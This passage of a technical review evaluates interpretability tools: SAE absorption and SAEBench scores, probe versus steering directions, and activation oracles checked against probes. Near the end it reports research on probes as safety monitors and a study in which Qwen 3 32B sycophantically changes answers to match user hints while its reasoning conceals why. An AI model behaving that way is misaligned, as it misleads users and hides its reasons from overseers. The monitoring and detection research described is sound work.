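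where p₁₁ is the probability that both features occur and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one does. In the paper's toy experiment, the general feature occurs 25% of the time and the specific one 5%, so p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. The penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, where the "starts with S" latent is silent on "short". Training has a reason to move towards absorption, and reconstruction error gives no sign of it.

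To measure absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues use the first letters of words and proceed as follows:

1. They train a logistic probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token.
2. They find the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, adding another latent only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
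3. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
4. On each of these words, they estimate the effect of removing each active latent on the model's spelling. The measure is the model's raw score (logit) for the right letter minus its average score for the other 25.
5. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

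absorption rate = number of absorbed words / number of words the probe correctly detects

The word "short" passes every test in an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. The probe correctly detects that the word starts with S. The main S latent, number 6510, has an F1 score of 0.81 over the whole task but is not active on this word. A word-specific latent, number 1085, is active instead. Its effect is more than 6, while every other latent's is well below 0.5, and its cosine similarity with the probe, 0.12, is above the threshold. "Short" therefore adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. If the probe correctly detected 2,000 words starting with S and 100 of them passed these tests, the rate would be 5%.

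The probe's classification errors have limited consequences because the spelling of each word is known. If the probe had missed "short", the word would have dropped out of both counts. But a probe that tended to miss the absorbed words would make absorption look rarer than it is.

The direction test is weak by itself. Activations in this model have 2,304 entries, so the cosine between two random directions typically deviates from zero by about 1/√2304 = 0.021. About 12% of unrelated latents would clear the 0.025 threshold by chance. Chanin and colleagues describe the threshold as a filter that takes little compute, and most of the evidence comes from removing latents. That evidence is available only through layer 17, because after that the model has already moved information about the letter to the position where it will produce its answer.

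To cover every layer, Karvonen and colleagues dropped the removal step and relied on the probe's direction. They measure how much each latent's contribution to the reconstruction points along that direction. Let m be the total from the main latents, o the total from other latents that point the same way, and t the component of the activation itself. If the probe is right about the word and m is less than t, then

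absorption score = o / (o + m)

and the score is zero if m is not less than t. The final figure is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose latent 1085 has the value 10 on "short". It contributes 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 along the probe's direction. The main latent contributes nothing, so the score is 1.2/1.2 = 1. If the main latent were weakly active and contributed 0.3, the score would be 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. The original metric would not have counted this partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive.

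The revised score is more sensitive, but it depends much more on the probe. Its published defaults set no minimum cosine similarity and no limit on how many latents can count as absorbing. Suppose the main latent contributes 3, ten unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each by chance, and other latents subtract 0.9. If the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly, the activation's component along the probe's direction is 3.1. Since 3 is less than 3.1, the word gets an absorption score of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, although no latent has replaced the main one. If the probe's direction also contained a property that merely correlates with the letter, latents for that property would count as absorbing too.

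### Scores based on damage to a probe

Two SAEBench scores measure how a probe's accuracy changes when researchers set latents to zero. Both scores adapt a method in which a person removes a bias from a classifier by deleting the latents responsible for it.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one task, the training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can use gender as well as profession. A second probe, trained to detect gender, ranks the latents by how much they contribute to its output. The researchers set the top n to zero and test the biased classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses:

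SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A_oracle is the accuracy of a third probe, trained directly on the profession. If the biased classifier scores 0.70, the oracle 0.95 and the repaired classifier 0.80, SCR is (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.95 − 0.70) = 0.4.

All three probes can distort this result. If the gender probe picks the wrong latents, the SAE gets a low score even if it has a clean set of gender latents. If the biased classifier barely used gender and scored 0.93, the denominator would be only 0.02, and a change of 0.01 in accuracy would move the score by 0.5. Human and automated judges in Karvonen and colleagues' study did find that the selected latents matched the intended concepts. But even routine choices in training the probes matter. On artificial data with known features, Chanin found that SCR's rank correlation with true SAE quality was 0.79 when the probes were trained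 on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. Each class has its own probe. Let A_j be the accuracy of probe j, and A_ij its accuracy after the researchers zero the latents most relevant to class i. In terms of accuracy lost,

TPP = average of (A_i − A_ii) − average over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_ij)

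If zeroing the latents for each profession lowers the accuracy of that profession's probe by 0.25 on average and the accuracy of the other probes by 0.03, the TPP score is 0.22. A high score means that each concept depends on its own small group of latents.

This reading assumes that the probes rely on the concepts in their labels. If the dentist probe relied on general medical vocabulary, zeroing a precise latent for dentists might barely affect it, and the SAE would lose credit for a good feature. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialized language model got higher TPP scores than those trained on the finished model. They caution against treating this as a fault in the metric, because the probes on the random model started from much lower accuracy, so the comparison may be misleading.

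### A supervised dictionary as the reference

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a complete reference dictionary from labels. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the repeated name and the order in which they appear. For each value v of an attribute, the reference feature is

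u_v = average activation over prompts with value v − average activation over all prompts

The reference reconstructs an activation by adding one such vector per attribute to the overall average. To change Mary to Anna, the researchers subtract the vector for Mary and add the one for Anna. These features are similar to a probe's direction because they come from the same kind of labels, but they are computed without a classifier.

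Makelov and colleagues tested the reference before using it to judge SAEs. They compared each edit with inserting the activation from a prompt that contained the other name. The two interventions led the model to the same prediction in more than 80% of cases for every attribute. A poor choice of attributes would have caused bad reconstructions or failed edits at this stage. SAEBench's letter and profession probes don't have to pass a comparable test of their influence on the model.

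SAEs fell short of this reference. Those trained on the task's own sentences could change the word order and, to a small extent, the name, but needed more edits than the reference. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more feature changes to have a noticeable effect, and did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions were random and frozen. The editing test searches for whichever latents work on each prompt, regardless of their meaning, to avoid penalizing an SAE for using different concepts. But the labels still determine which edits count as useful, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may overlook dictionaries that don't fit the attributes people chose.

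### What the scores reward

A developer who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best scores selects for concepts that someone chose to label. With 35 tasks and k = 1, SAEBench's sparse probing uses at most 35 latents, about 0.05% of a dictionary with 65,000. An SAE that learned a thousand real but unlabelled features would not score higher for them, and it could score lower than an SAE that used those latents for professions and news topics.

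The choice of labels also affects which level of detail counts as correct. As with the 50 kinds of harmful request, an SAE that splits a broad label into accurate narrower latents does worse at k = 1 than one that merges them. Labelled datasets tend to use broad categories, which may favour designs with broad latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the smallest has to reconstruct activations by itself, did best in SAEBench on absorption, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, although they reconstructed activations less well than two rival designs. Their higher scores may reflect a real improvement that reconstruction error misses, or partly a better fit to the kind of concept people label.

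Papers on new designs still use these tests. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents a design meant to learn hierarchies of features, measures absorption and splitting with the first-letter task and counts a latent as representing a letter if the latent's F1 score exceeds 0.4. The test is relevant because a hierarchical design should reduce absorption, but 26 letters are a small sample of the hierarchies in a language model.

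The defence of these scores is that they detect specific failures people can check. Anyone can verify that "short" starts with S, and the removal experiment showed that the model used the information in latent 1085. Absorption has a known cause that applies to any hierarchy, so spelling is a convenient example of a general problem. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of published ones. Makelov and colleagues used their labels to find another failure. At one location in the model, SAEs learned features for the name that appears once but few for the repeated name, although the model used both. When the researchers weakened the signal in the activations for the name that appears once, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name.

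Probes can also be very accurate when the labels are exact and the concept is a direction. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.9999. If an SAE has no good latent for a concept that the model demonstrably uses, that is a real shortcoming even if the concept isn't representative. A good score supports a weaker conclusion because it provides little evidence about latents that the tasks didn't test. Karvonen and colleagues list this among their benchmark's limitations.

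### Reliability and agreement

Even as measures of labelled concepts, some of these scores are unreliable. In 2026 Chanin, who is also an author of SAEBench, ran its evaluations five times on the same Gemma SAE with different random seeds. The variation between runs shows how far apart two SAEs must score before a single run of each can separate them with 95% confidence:

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
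|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| SAEBench sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A TPP score would have to almost double before a single run could establish an improvement.

SCR and TPP also failed tests of whether they measure SAE quality. When Chanin scored four SAEs repeatedly during training, TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR with the standard ten latents fell for two of them. On artificial data, a perfect SAE, whose latents were the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP with ten latents was almost uncorrelated with how closely the SAEs matched the true features. Chanin advises against using either score.

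Sparse probing did better. On the artificial data, its correlation with SAE quality was between 0.48 and 0.87 for labels that corresponded to features the SAEs could be expected to learn, or to simple combinations of them. However, it distinguishes poorly between SAEs when scores are high. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their dictionaries matched the true features to quite different degrees. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the scores because it has more tasks and fits the probes more carefully.

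The scores agree with one another only when the SAEs are very different. Across two designs at two levels of sparsity, the average rank correlation between SAEBench's informative scores was 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Across four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one training setting, it was 0.08. Some disagreement is reasonable, since an SAE can reconstruct well and separate concepts badly, but that doesn't easily explain why sparse probing with one latent and with ten ranked the similar SAEs in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4. When Chanin retrained the four variants from three random seeds, a different variant scored highest on one-latent sparse probing each time, so a developer who trained each variant once and relied on that score would have chosen largely by chance.

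Chanin left absorption out of the audit because it diagnoses a particular failure and isn't meant to measure overall quality. The audit therefore gives no noise estimate for absorption, the SAEBench score that depends most directly on a probe's direction.

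## Why the direction that detects a concept differs from the one that steers it

The absorption score treats a probe's weight vector as the direction in which a model represents a concept. Researchers often make the same assumption when they use a probe to check a steering vector. They may compute the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the probe's weights, and take a low value as a sign that one is wrong. They may score labelled examples along the steering vector, as if it were a probe, and measure how well the classes separate. Or they may steer with the probe's weights and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

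The mathematics of linear classifiers gives a reason to expect that one direction detects a concept and a different one controls it, and recent experiments usually find two directions. Each check, however, is based on the assumption that a single direction does both.

### Filters and patterns

Let Δ be the mean difference, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, a table of how much each entry of the activation varies among texts of the same class and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. A probe with weights w gives the two classes average scores that differ by w·Δ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. A good detector has a large gap relative to this spread, so the best linear detector maximizes

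(w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The maximum occurs where Σw is proportional to Δ, which gives

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, no score has a higher AUROC than the projection onto Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. Logistic regression approaches the same direction as the amount of training data grows.

The factor Σ⁻¹ moves weight away from directions in which texts of the same class differ a lot. It can also put a large weight on an entry that contains no information about the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this effect for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the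 first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second electrode gets as much weight as the first although it picks up none of the signal, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate brain activity could cut in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it extracts a signal, and distinguish it from the pattern, the direction in which the data move when the signal changes. They proved that multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern, up to a scale factor. For a probe, the relevant covariance Σ_h covers the activations of both classes together. It consists of the within-class part and a part due to the gap between the classes:

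Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ

where π is the share of positive examples. Multiplying this by the best detector gives

Σ_h w = ΣΣ⁻¹Δ + π(1 − π)Δ(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ] Δ

The bracket is a single positive number, so the pattern points along the mean difference. This makes the best detector the filter and the mean difference the pattern of the same signal. The two would point the same way if, for example, all entries of the activations varied independently and by the same amount, but in real activations they don't.

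Steering with the pattern makes intuitive sense because adding the mean difference moves the average negative example to the average positive one, whereas part of the filter exists only to cancel noise. But the derivation covers only the activations, not the layers that process them next. If a later layer computed the same weighted sum as the probe, a push along the probe's weights would change that sum more than any other push of equal length. Only experiments can settle which direction steers better in a given model.

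### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two entries, each with a within-class variance of 1, and the within-class correlation between them is 0.9. The class means differ only in the first entry, by 1, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Multiplying it by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, gives (1, −0.9)/0.19, so the best detector points along (1, −0.9).

| Direction | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
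|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Best detector, (1, −0.9) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The second entry has the same mean in both classes, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry from the first removes most of that noise without reducing the gap between the classes. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1/√1.81 = 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. Multiplying the detector by Σ gives (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along the mean difference.

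Suppose a researcher wants to steer the model by raising the first entry by 1. Adding the mean difference, (1, 0), leaves the second entry unchanged. Adding (1, −0.9) also lowers the second entry, although the two normally rise together. Measured against the normal spread of activations, taking the correlation into account, the first change is 2.3 standard deviations and the second is 4.2. If the model's behaviour depends only on the first entry, the mean difference has the same effect with less disturbance.

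Both vectors in this example are exactly right for their purpose, so a low cosine between them does not show that either is wrong. A fairer test would convert the probe's weights into a pattern before taking the cosine. But if the steering vector is the mean difference computed from the same labelled texts, the match follows from the algebra and is not independent evidence.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the distinction also applies to SAEs. An SAE's encoder directions detect features and its decoder directions write them into the reconstruction, so decoder directions are the more natural choice for steering. Chanin and colleagues looked for the "starts with S" latent by comparing encoder directions with a probe's weights, both of which detect features.

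### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ keeps the covariance correction, so the direction stays close to a discriminating probe. As λ grows, the correction matters less and the direction approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In the two-dimensional example τ is 1, and λ = τ gives the direction (1, −0.45), which has an AUROC of 0.87 and a cosine of 0.91 with the mean difference.

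The experiments tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. The truthfulness experiments used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. The sentiment experiments used Yelp reviews, and measured how much steering shifted the model from negative to positive words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

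A direction can appear to steer well because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the steering effects of all directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount. This equalizes the disturbance on neutral text, though not necessarily on the task itself.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

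Most of this follows if only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. A direction's relative effect is then its cosine with the mean difference times its relative strength. Directions at the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, but the limit on side effects allowed them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00, although the formula consistently underestimated the steering effects in Gemma.

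The texts used for detection differed from the steering prompts, so Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with more closely matched texts. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ relative to that of the mean difference:

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
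| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were. But the mean difference doesn't always steer better. In Gemma, using the matched truthfulness prompts reduced its effect from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at λ = τ then steered better.

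A sweep over ten layers gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early Llama layer where steering towards truthfulness barely worked. Neighbouring layers of the same three models are not independent tests, so the result is better evidence that the choice of layer hardly matters than that the finding holds for other models or concepts.

The exact direction that steered best was much less stable. With the original sentiment texts, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness with the original texts, no intermediate direction beat the mean difference by the 10% Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance. With matched texts, one beat it by 87% in Gemma, mainly because the mean difference had become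 weaker. When they rotated activations towards the direction instead of adding it, intermediate directions beat the mean difference by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen, but this method allowed a larger intervention with those directions on the task texts.

How much the detecting and steering directions differ also depends on the concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" to make them answer "I don't know" to factual questions. Where the models' wrong answers varied between samples, steering with the mean difference raised abstention by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly weaker only in Llama.

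These results are for directions computed from the formula, and a logistic probe trained on few examples can learn a different direction. They are still good evidence against using a probe's weights for steering without testing them first.

### Moving directions between models

Filters and patterns also need different treatment when researchers move them between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so they sent it through the map M from model A to model B. A probe scores activations, so to use A's probe, with weights w, in B, they had to translate B's activations back into A's space with a separately fitted reverse map R. This is equivalent to giving B a probe with weights Rᵀw.

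The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the target's steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 pairings of models and concepts. This suggests that the directions that detect a concept correspond more closely across models than the directions that steer it, but the evidence is fairly weak. Nine of the 12 pairings were inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance. AUROC also compresses differences near its maximum, and on a scale that avoids this, the probes had the advantage in only nine pairings. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so they may account for part of the lost steering effect.

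Cosine similarity can be a misleading guide to whether a transferred vector will steer a model. The "unknown" vector from Qwen had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own, so it pointed partly the opposite way. It still raised Gemma's abstention on uncertain errors by 7 points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own vector and 1 for a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering, so any useful vector has a lower cosine with it. They did not test the reversed vector, and doing so would have made the case stronger.

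Steering vectors for the same behaviour in the same model can also point in quite different directions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from the same samples in seven prompt formats. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format clearly steered better than the others.

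### AxBench and its revisions

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents for Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and the Gemma models' ordinary answers to instructions served as texts without it. They trained most methods on 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included hard negatives, texts in which GPT-4o-mini used a word related to the concept in another sense.

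To test steering, the researchers added each method's vector while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the score zero, so a vector gets no credit for expressing the concept in nonsense. The researchers used half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to score it.

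| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen for its AUROC on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but its steering score was less than half the mean difference's. SAE latents chosen by description were far worse than the probe at detection but better at steering. Choosing latents by detection accuracy instead greatly improved detection and slightly lowered the steering score. Ranking these methods by detection would therefore be a poor guide to how well they steer.

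The detection test doesn't separate the better methods very well. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the texts with and without a concept must differ a lot in vocabulary. That may be why the mean difference matched the probe on this test but fell well behind it on truthfulness and sentiment in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

A single direction can both detect and steer a concept fairly well if it is trained for both, but an ordinary probe is trained only for detection. ReFT-r1 learns one vector with a training objective that rewards both. It detected concepts about as well as the probe and steered more than twice as well as the mean difference.

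In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) dispute the low steering scores for SAEs, arguing that Wu and colleagues used many latents that react to a concept in the input but don't produce it in the output. One latent in a Gemma 2 model is active on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school". Another isn't active on the word "hair", but amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. Few latents both reacted to a concept in the input and produced it in the output. Latents in early layers mostly reacted to the input, and those in late layers mostly affected the output.

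To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues compute an output score. They first list the tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours when multiplied directly by the model's output matrix, a technique known as the logit lens. Then they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether those tokens become likely. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave these steering scores on Gemma 2 9B:

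| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, unfiltered, in Arad and colleagues' replication | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, filtered by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.322 | 0.158 |

Filtering explains most of the improvement at layer 20 but only a quarter of it at layer 31. The filter also drops concepts whose latents don't pass, whereas the mean difference's score covers all 500 concepts. So the comparison shows that some latents steer well, but not that SAEs beat the mean difference on the same concepts.

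A later paper, *From Input to Output* (2026), judges latents by descriptions of both what activates them and what they do to the output. To account for the dropped concepts, it plots the steering score against the share of concepts retained. On Gemma-2-2B, the area under this curve was 30.5% higher with this method than with the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than with no filter. This suggests that the output score did slightly worse than no filter in this setting.

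Jørgensen and Hansen used labels to choose latents instead. They matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, filtered them by output score and kept the 50 best matches. These latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method, but not as well as prompting. The result applies to the best-matched latents, not to a list of concepts chosen in advance, and the SAE loses its advantage of not needing labels because this selection method requires them.

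Even if a probe's direction is a weak steering vector, it may still suggest which latents to test for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not the best way to select them for steering, and that latents whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well.

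### Whether separation predicts steering

Even if a probe's weights make a poor steering vector, its accuracy might indicate which concepts are easy to steer. Braun and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. They measured how well positive and negative examples separated along the line between the two class averages, dividing the gap between the averages by the spread within a class. Datasets with better separation had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way. Overall, the vectors were unreliable and moved about a third of samples away from the intended answer, ranging from 3 to 50% across datasets.

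Good separation along the direction that best detects a concept is weaker evidence that steering will work. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) repeated the separation analysis with the logistic regression direction and the covariance-corrected direction. On a dataset that was hard to steer, the two classes overlapped along the mean difference but separated completely, or almost completely, along the other two directions. The gap between the classes was still smaller on less steerable datasets. However, Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers. Activations in this model have 4,096 entries, and with more entries than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training data, even with random labels. Separation on new examples would be a better test.

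Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to steer. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, the best truthfulness detector in Llama had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, but the effect of steering with the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011 between the same layers. Information can thus remain decodable at later layers, where changing it has little effect on the answer. For sentiment, detection was again almost equally good at both layers, but the steering effect rose from 0.300 to 1.135.

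*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studies the logit lens as a predictor of where steering works, because it reads activations the same way as the model's output layer. On geography questions, a small neural network recovered the right answer from the activations every time, but the logit lens did so only 28% of the time. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a similar gap on medical exam questions, where a probe detected one type of failure with an accuracy above 0.8, compared with about 0.59 for the logit lens. Steering with the probe's direction did not correct the failures, and it lowered exam accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

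When researchers steer with a probe's weights, they also need a measure of success that doesn't come from the probe. Adding αw to an activation raises the probe's score by α‖w‖², so a large enough α can raise the score to any level. *RAPTOR* (2026) sets the strength at each layer to bring the probe's probability to about 0.9999, and almost always succeeds. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee good text, and adds a blinded evaluation of the outputs by a language model. The median strengths were between 3.6 and 12.4, but some settings needed a strength of up to 249.

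Applying the probe differently may reduce the damage. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) compares ordinary addition with a method it calls dual steering. Both promoted the target concept, but dual steering changed other concepts less. The method still depends on the probe's quality, because it assumes the probe's score doesn't mix the target with other concepts.

### Removal as a third check

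A direction can pass tests of detection and steering even if the model doesn't normally use it. In the abstention experiment, random directions with the same side effect raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7 points in Llama and 9 in Qwen. A push in almost any direction can change an answer that was nearly undecided. One proposed standard for probes used as safety monitors therefore also requires the behaviour to weaken when researchers remove the direction from the activations, using the same projection as in amnesic probing. This tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction, and not only whether changing the activations along it is enough to alter the behaviour.

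The result of a removal check can depend on whether researchers remove the filter (the best detector's direction) or the pattern (the mean difference). In the two-dimensional example, removing the pattern leaves only the second entry, which is the same for both classes, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. Removing the filter, (1, −0.9), leaves the component along (0.9, 1), where the classes still differ, with an AUROC of 0.63. A model could keep using that difference, and the probe would then fail the check even though it had correctly detected a concept the model uses.

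The mean difference can fail too if the classes differ in more than the concept. Suppose the first entry represents the concept, the second represents formality, and the positive texts are much more formal, so that the mean difference is (1, 3). On new texts where formality doesn't vary with the concept, removing this direction takes away only a tenth of the concept's effect on the first entry. The failed check would then be evidence of a confound in the training texts.

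A negative result can also mean that the model stores a second copy of the information elsewhere. A positive result needs a control, because removing any direction that accounts for much of the variation in activations may damage the model generally. A random direction is a weak control because it usually accounts for very little of that variation. A better control is a direction that is unrelated to the concept but accounts for about as much variation, along with a check that the model still performs normally on other tasks.

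## Checking plain-language activation decoders against probes

Researchers can check an activation decoder against a probe by asking the decoder about the property the probe was trained to predict, then comparing their scores. They can't use cosine similarity, as they do to compare a steering vector with a probe's weights, because the decoder outputs sentences. They can also use a probe to establish that an activation contains some information before counting its absence from the decoder's output as an error. The reliability of either comparison depends partly on how the decoder was trained.

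### How decoders learn to describe activations

Developers of activation oracles fine-tune a language model, usually a copy of the target model under study, on questions whose answers they already know. Anthropic describes three kinds of training data. In the first, the target runs with a system prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and the oracle learns to answer questions about the target's behaviour. A model that can read the system prompt writes the correct answers. The second kind consists of the seven labelled classification datasets. In the third, the oracle learns to produce the text that came before or after the activation's position. This task needs no labels, and it supplies about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 2026).

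An oracle can also give a numerical score. The researcher asks a yes/no question and subtracts the oracle's logit for "No" from its logit for "Yes". AUROC measures how well this difference ranks the examples. Anthropic hopes that oracles can serve as probes "on demand", since checking a new property would take only a question instead of the labels and training that each new probe needs.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn without questions. Their first model, the verbalizer, writes a description z of an activation h, and their second, the reconstructor, returns an activation ĥ(z). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 and train both models to reduce the reconstruction loss

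L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. The denominator is the loss from guessing the mean every time. If guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.50 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

Without further training, copies of the target model wrote nonsense when given activations, so the team first trained them on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would need to track to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that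 improved the reconstruction. The loss never measures whether a description is true, so a false statement can earn as much reward as a true one if it helps the reconstructor.

### The probe as a rival

Jakkli and colleagues compared how well an oracle and a probe detect sycophancy. They used about 200 everyday ethical dilemmas on which Qwen 3 32B, an open model, reliably changed its answer when the prompt hinted at the user's preference. The model's written reasoning then defended the new answer without mentioning the user. From activations over the whole response, the oracle distinguished sycophantic responses from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60, while a dense probe on the same activations scored 0.77. The post's summary gives the oracle's score as about 0.55, but the body reports that number for a different task, predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B.

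The comparison fails because the researchers scored the probe on its own training examples, so fitting accidental patterns in them could raise its score. The test set had ten prompts with a hint and ten without. An activation has far more entries than that, so an unrestricted linear classifier could score 1.0 even on random labels, as in Braun's separation analysis. The probe's lower score of 0.77 may reflect a penalty on the weights, or the use of many activations from each response, but it doesn't measure how well the probe would do on new prompts. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably an overestimate. The oracle had never trained on these labels, so its score isn't inflated in this way. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels would show how much of the 0.77 came from fitting noise.

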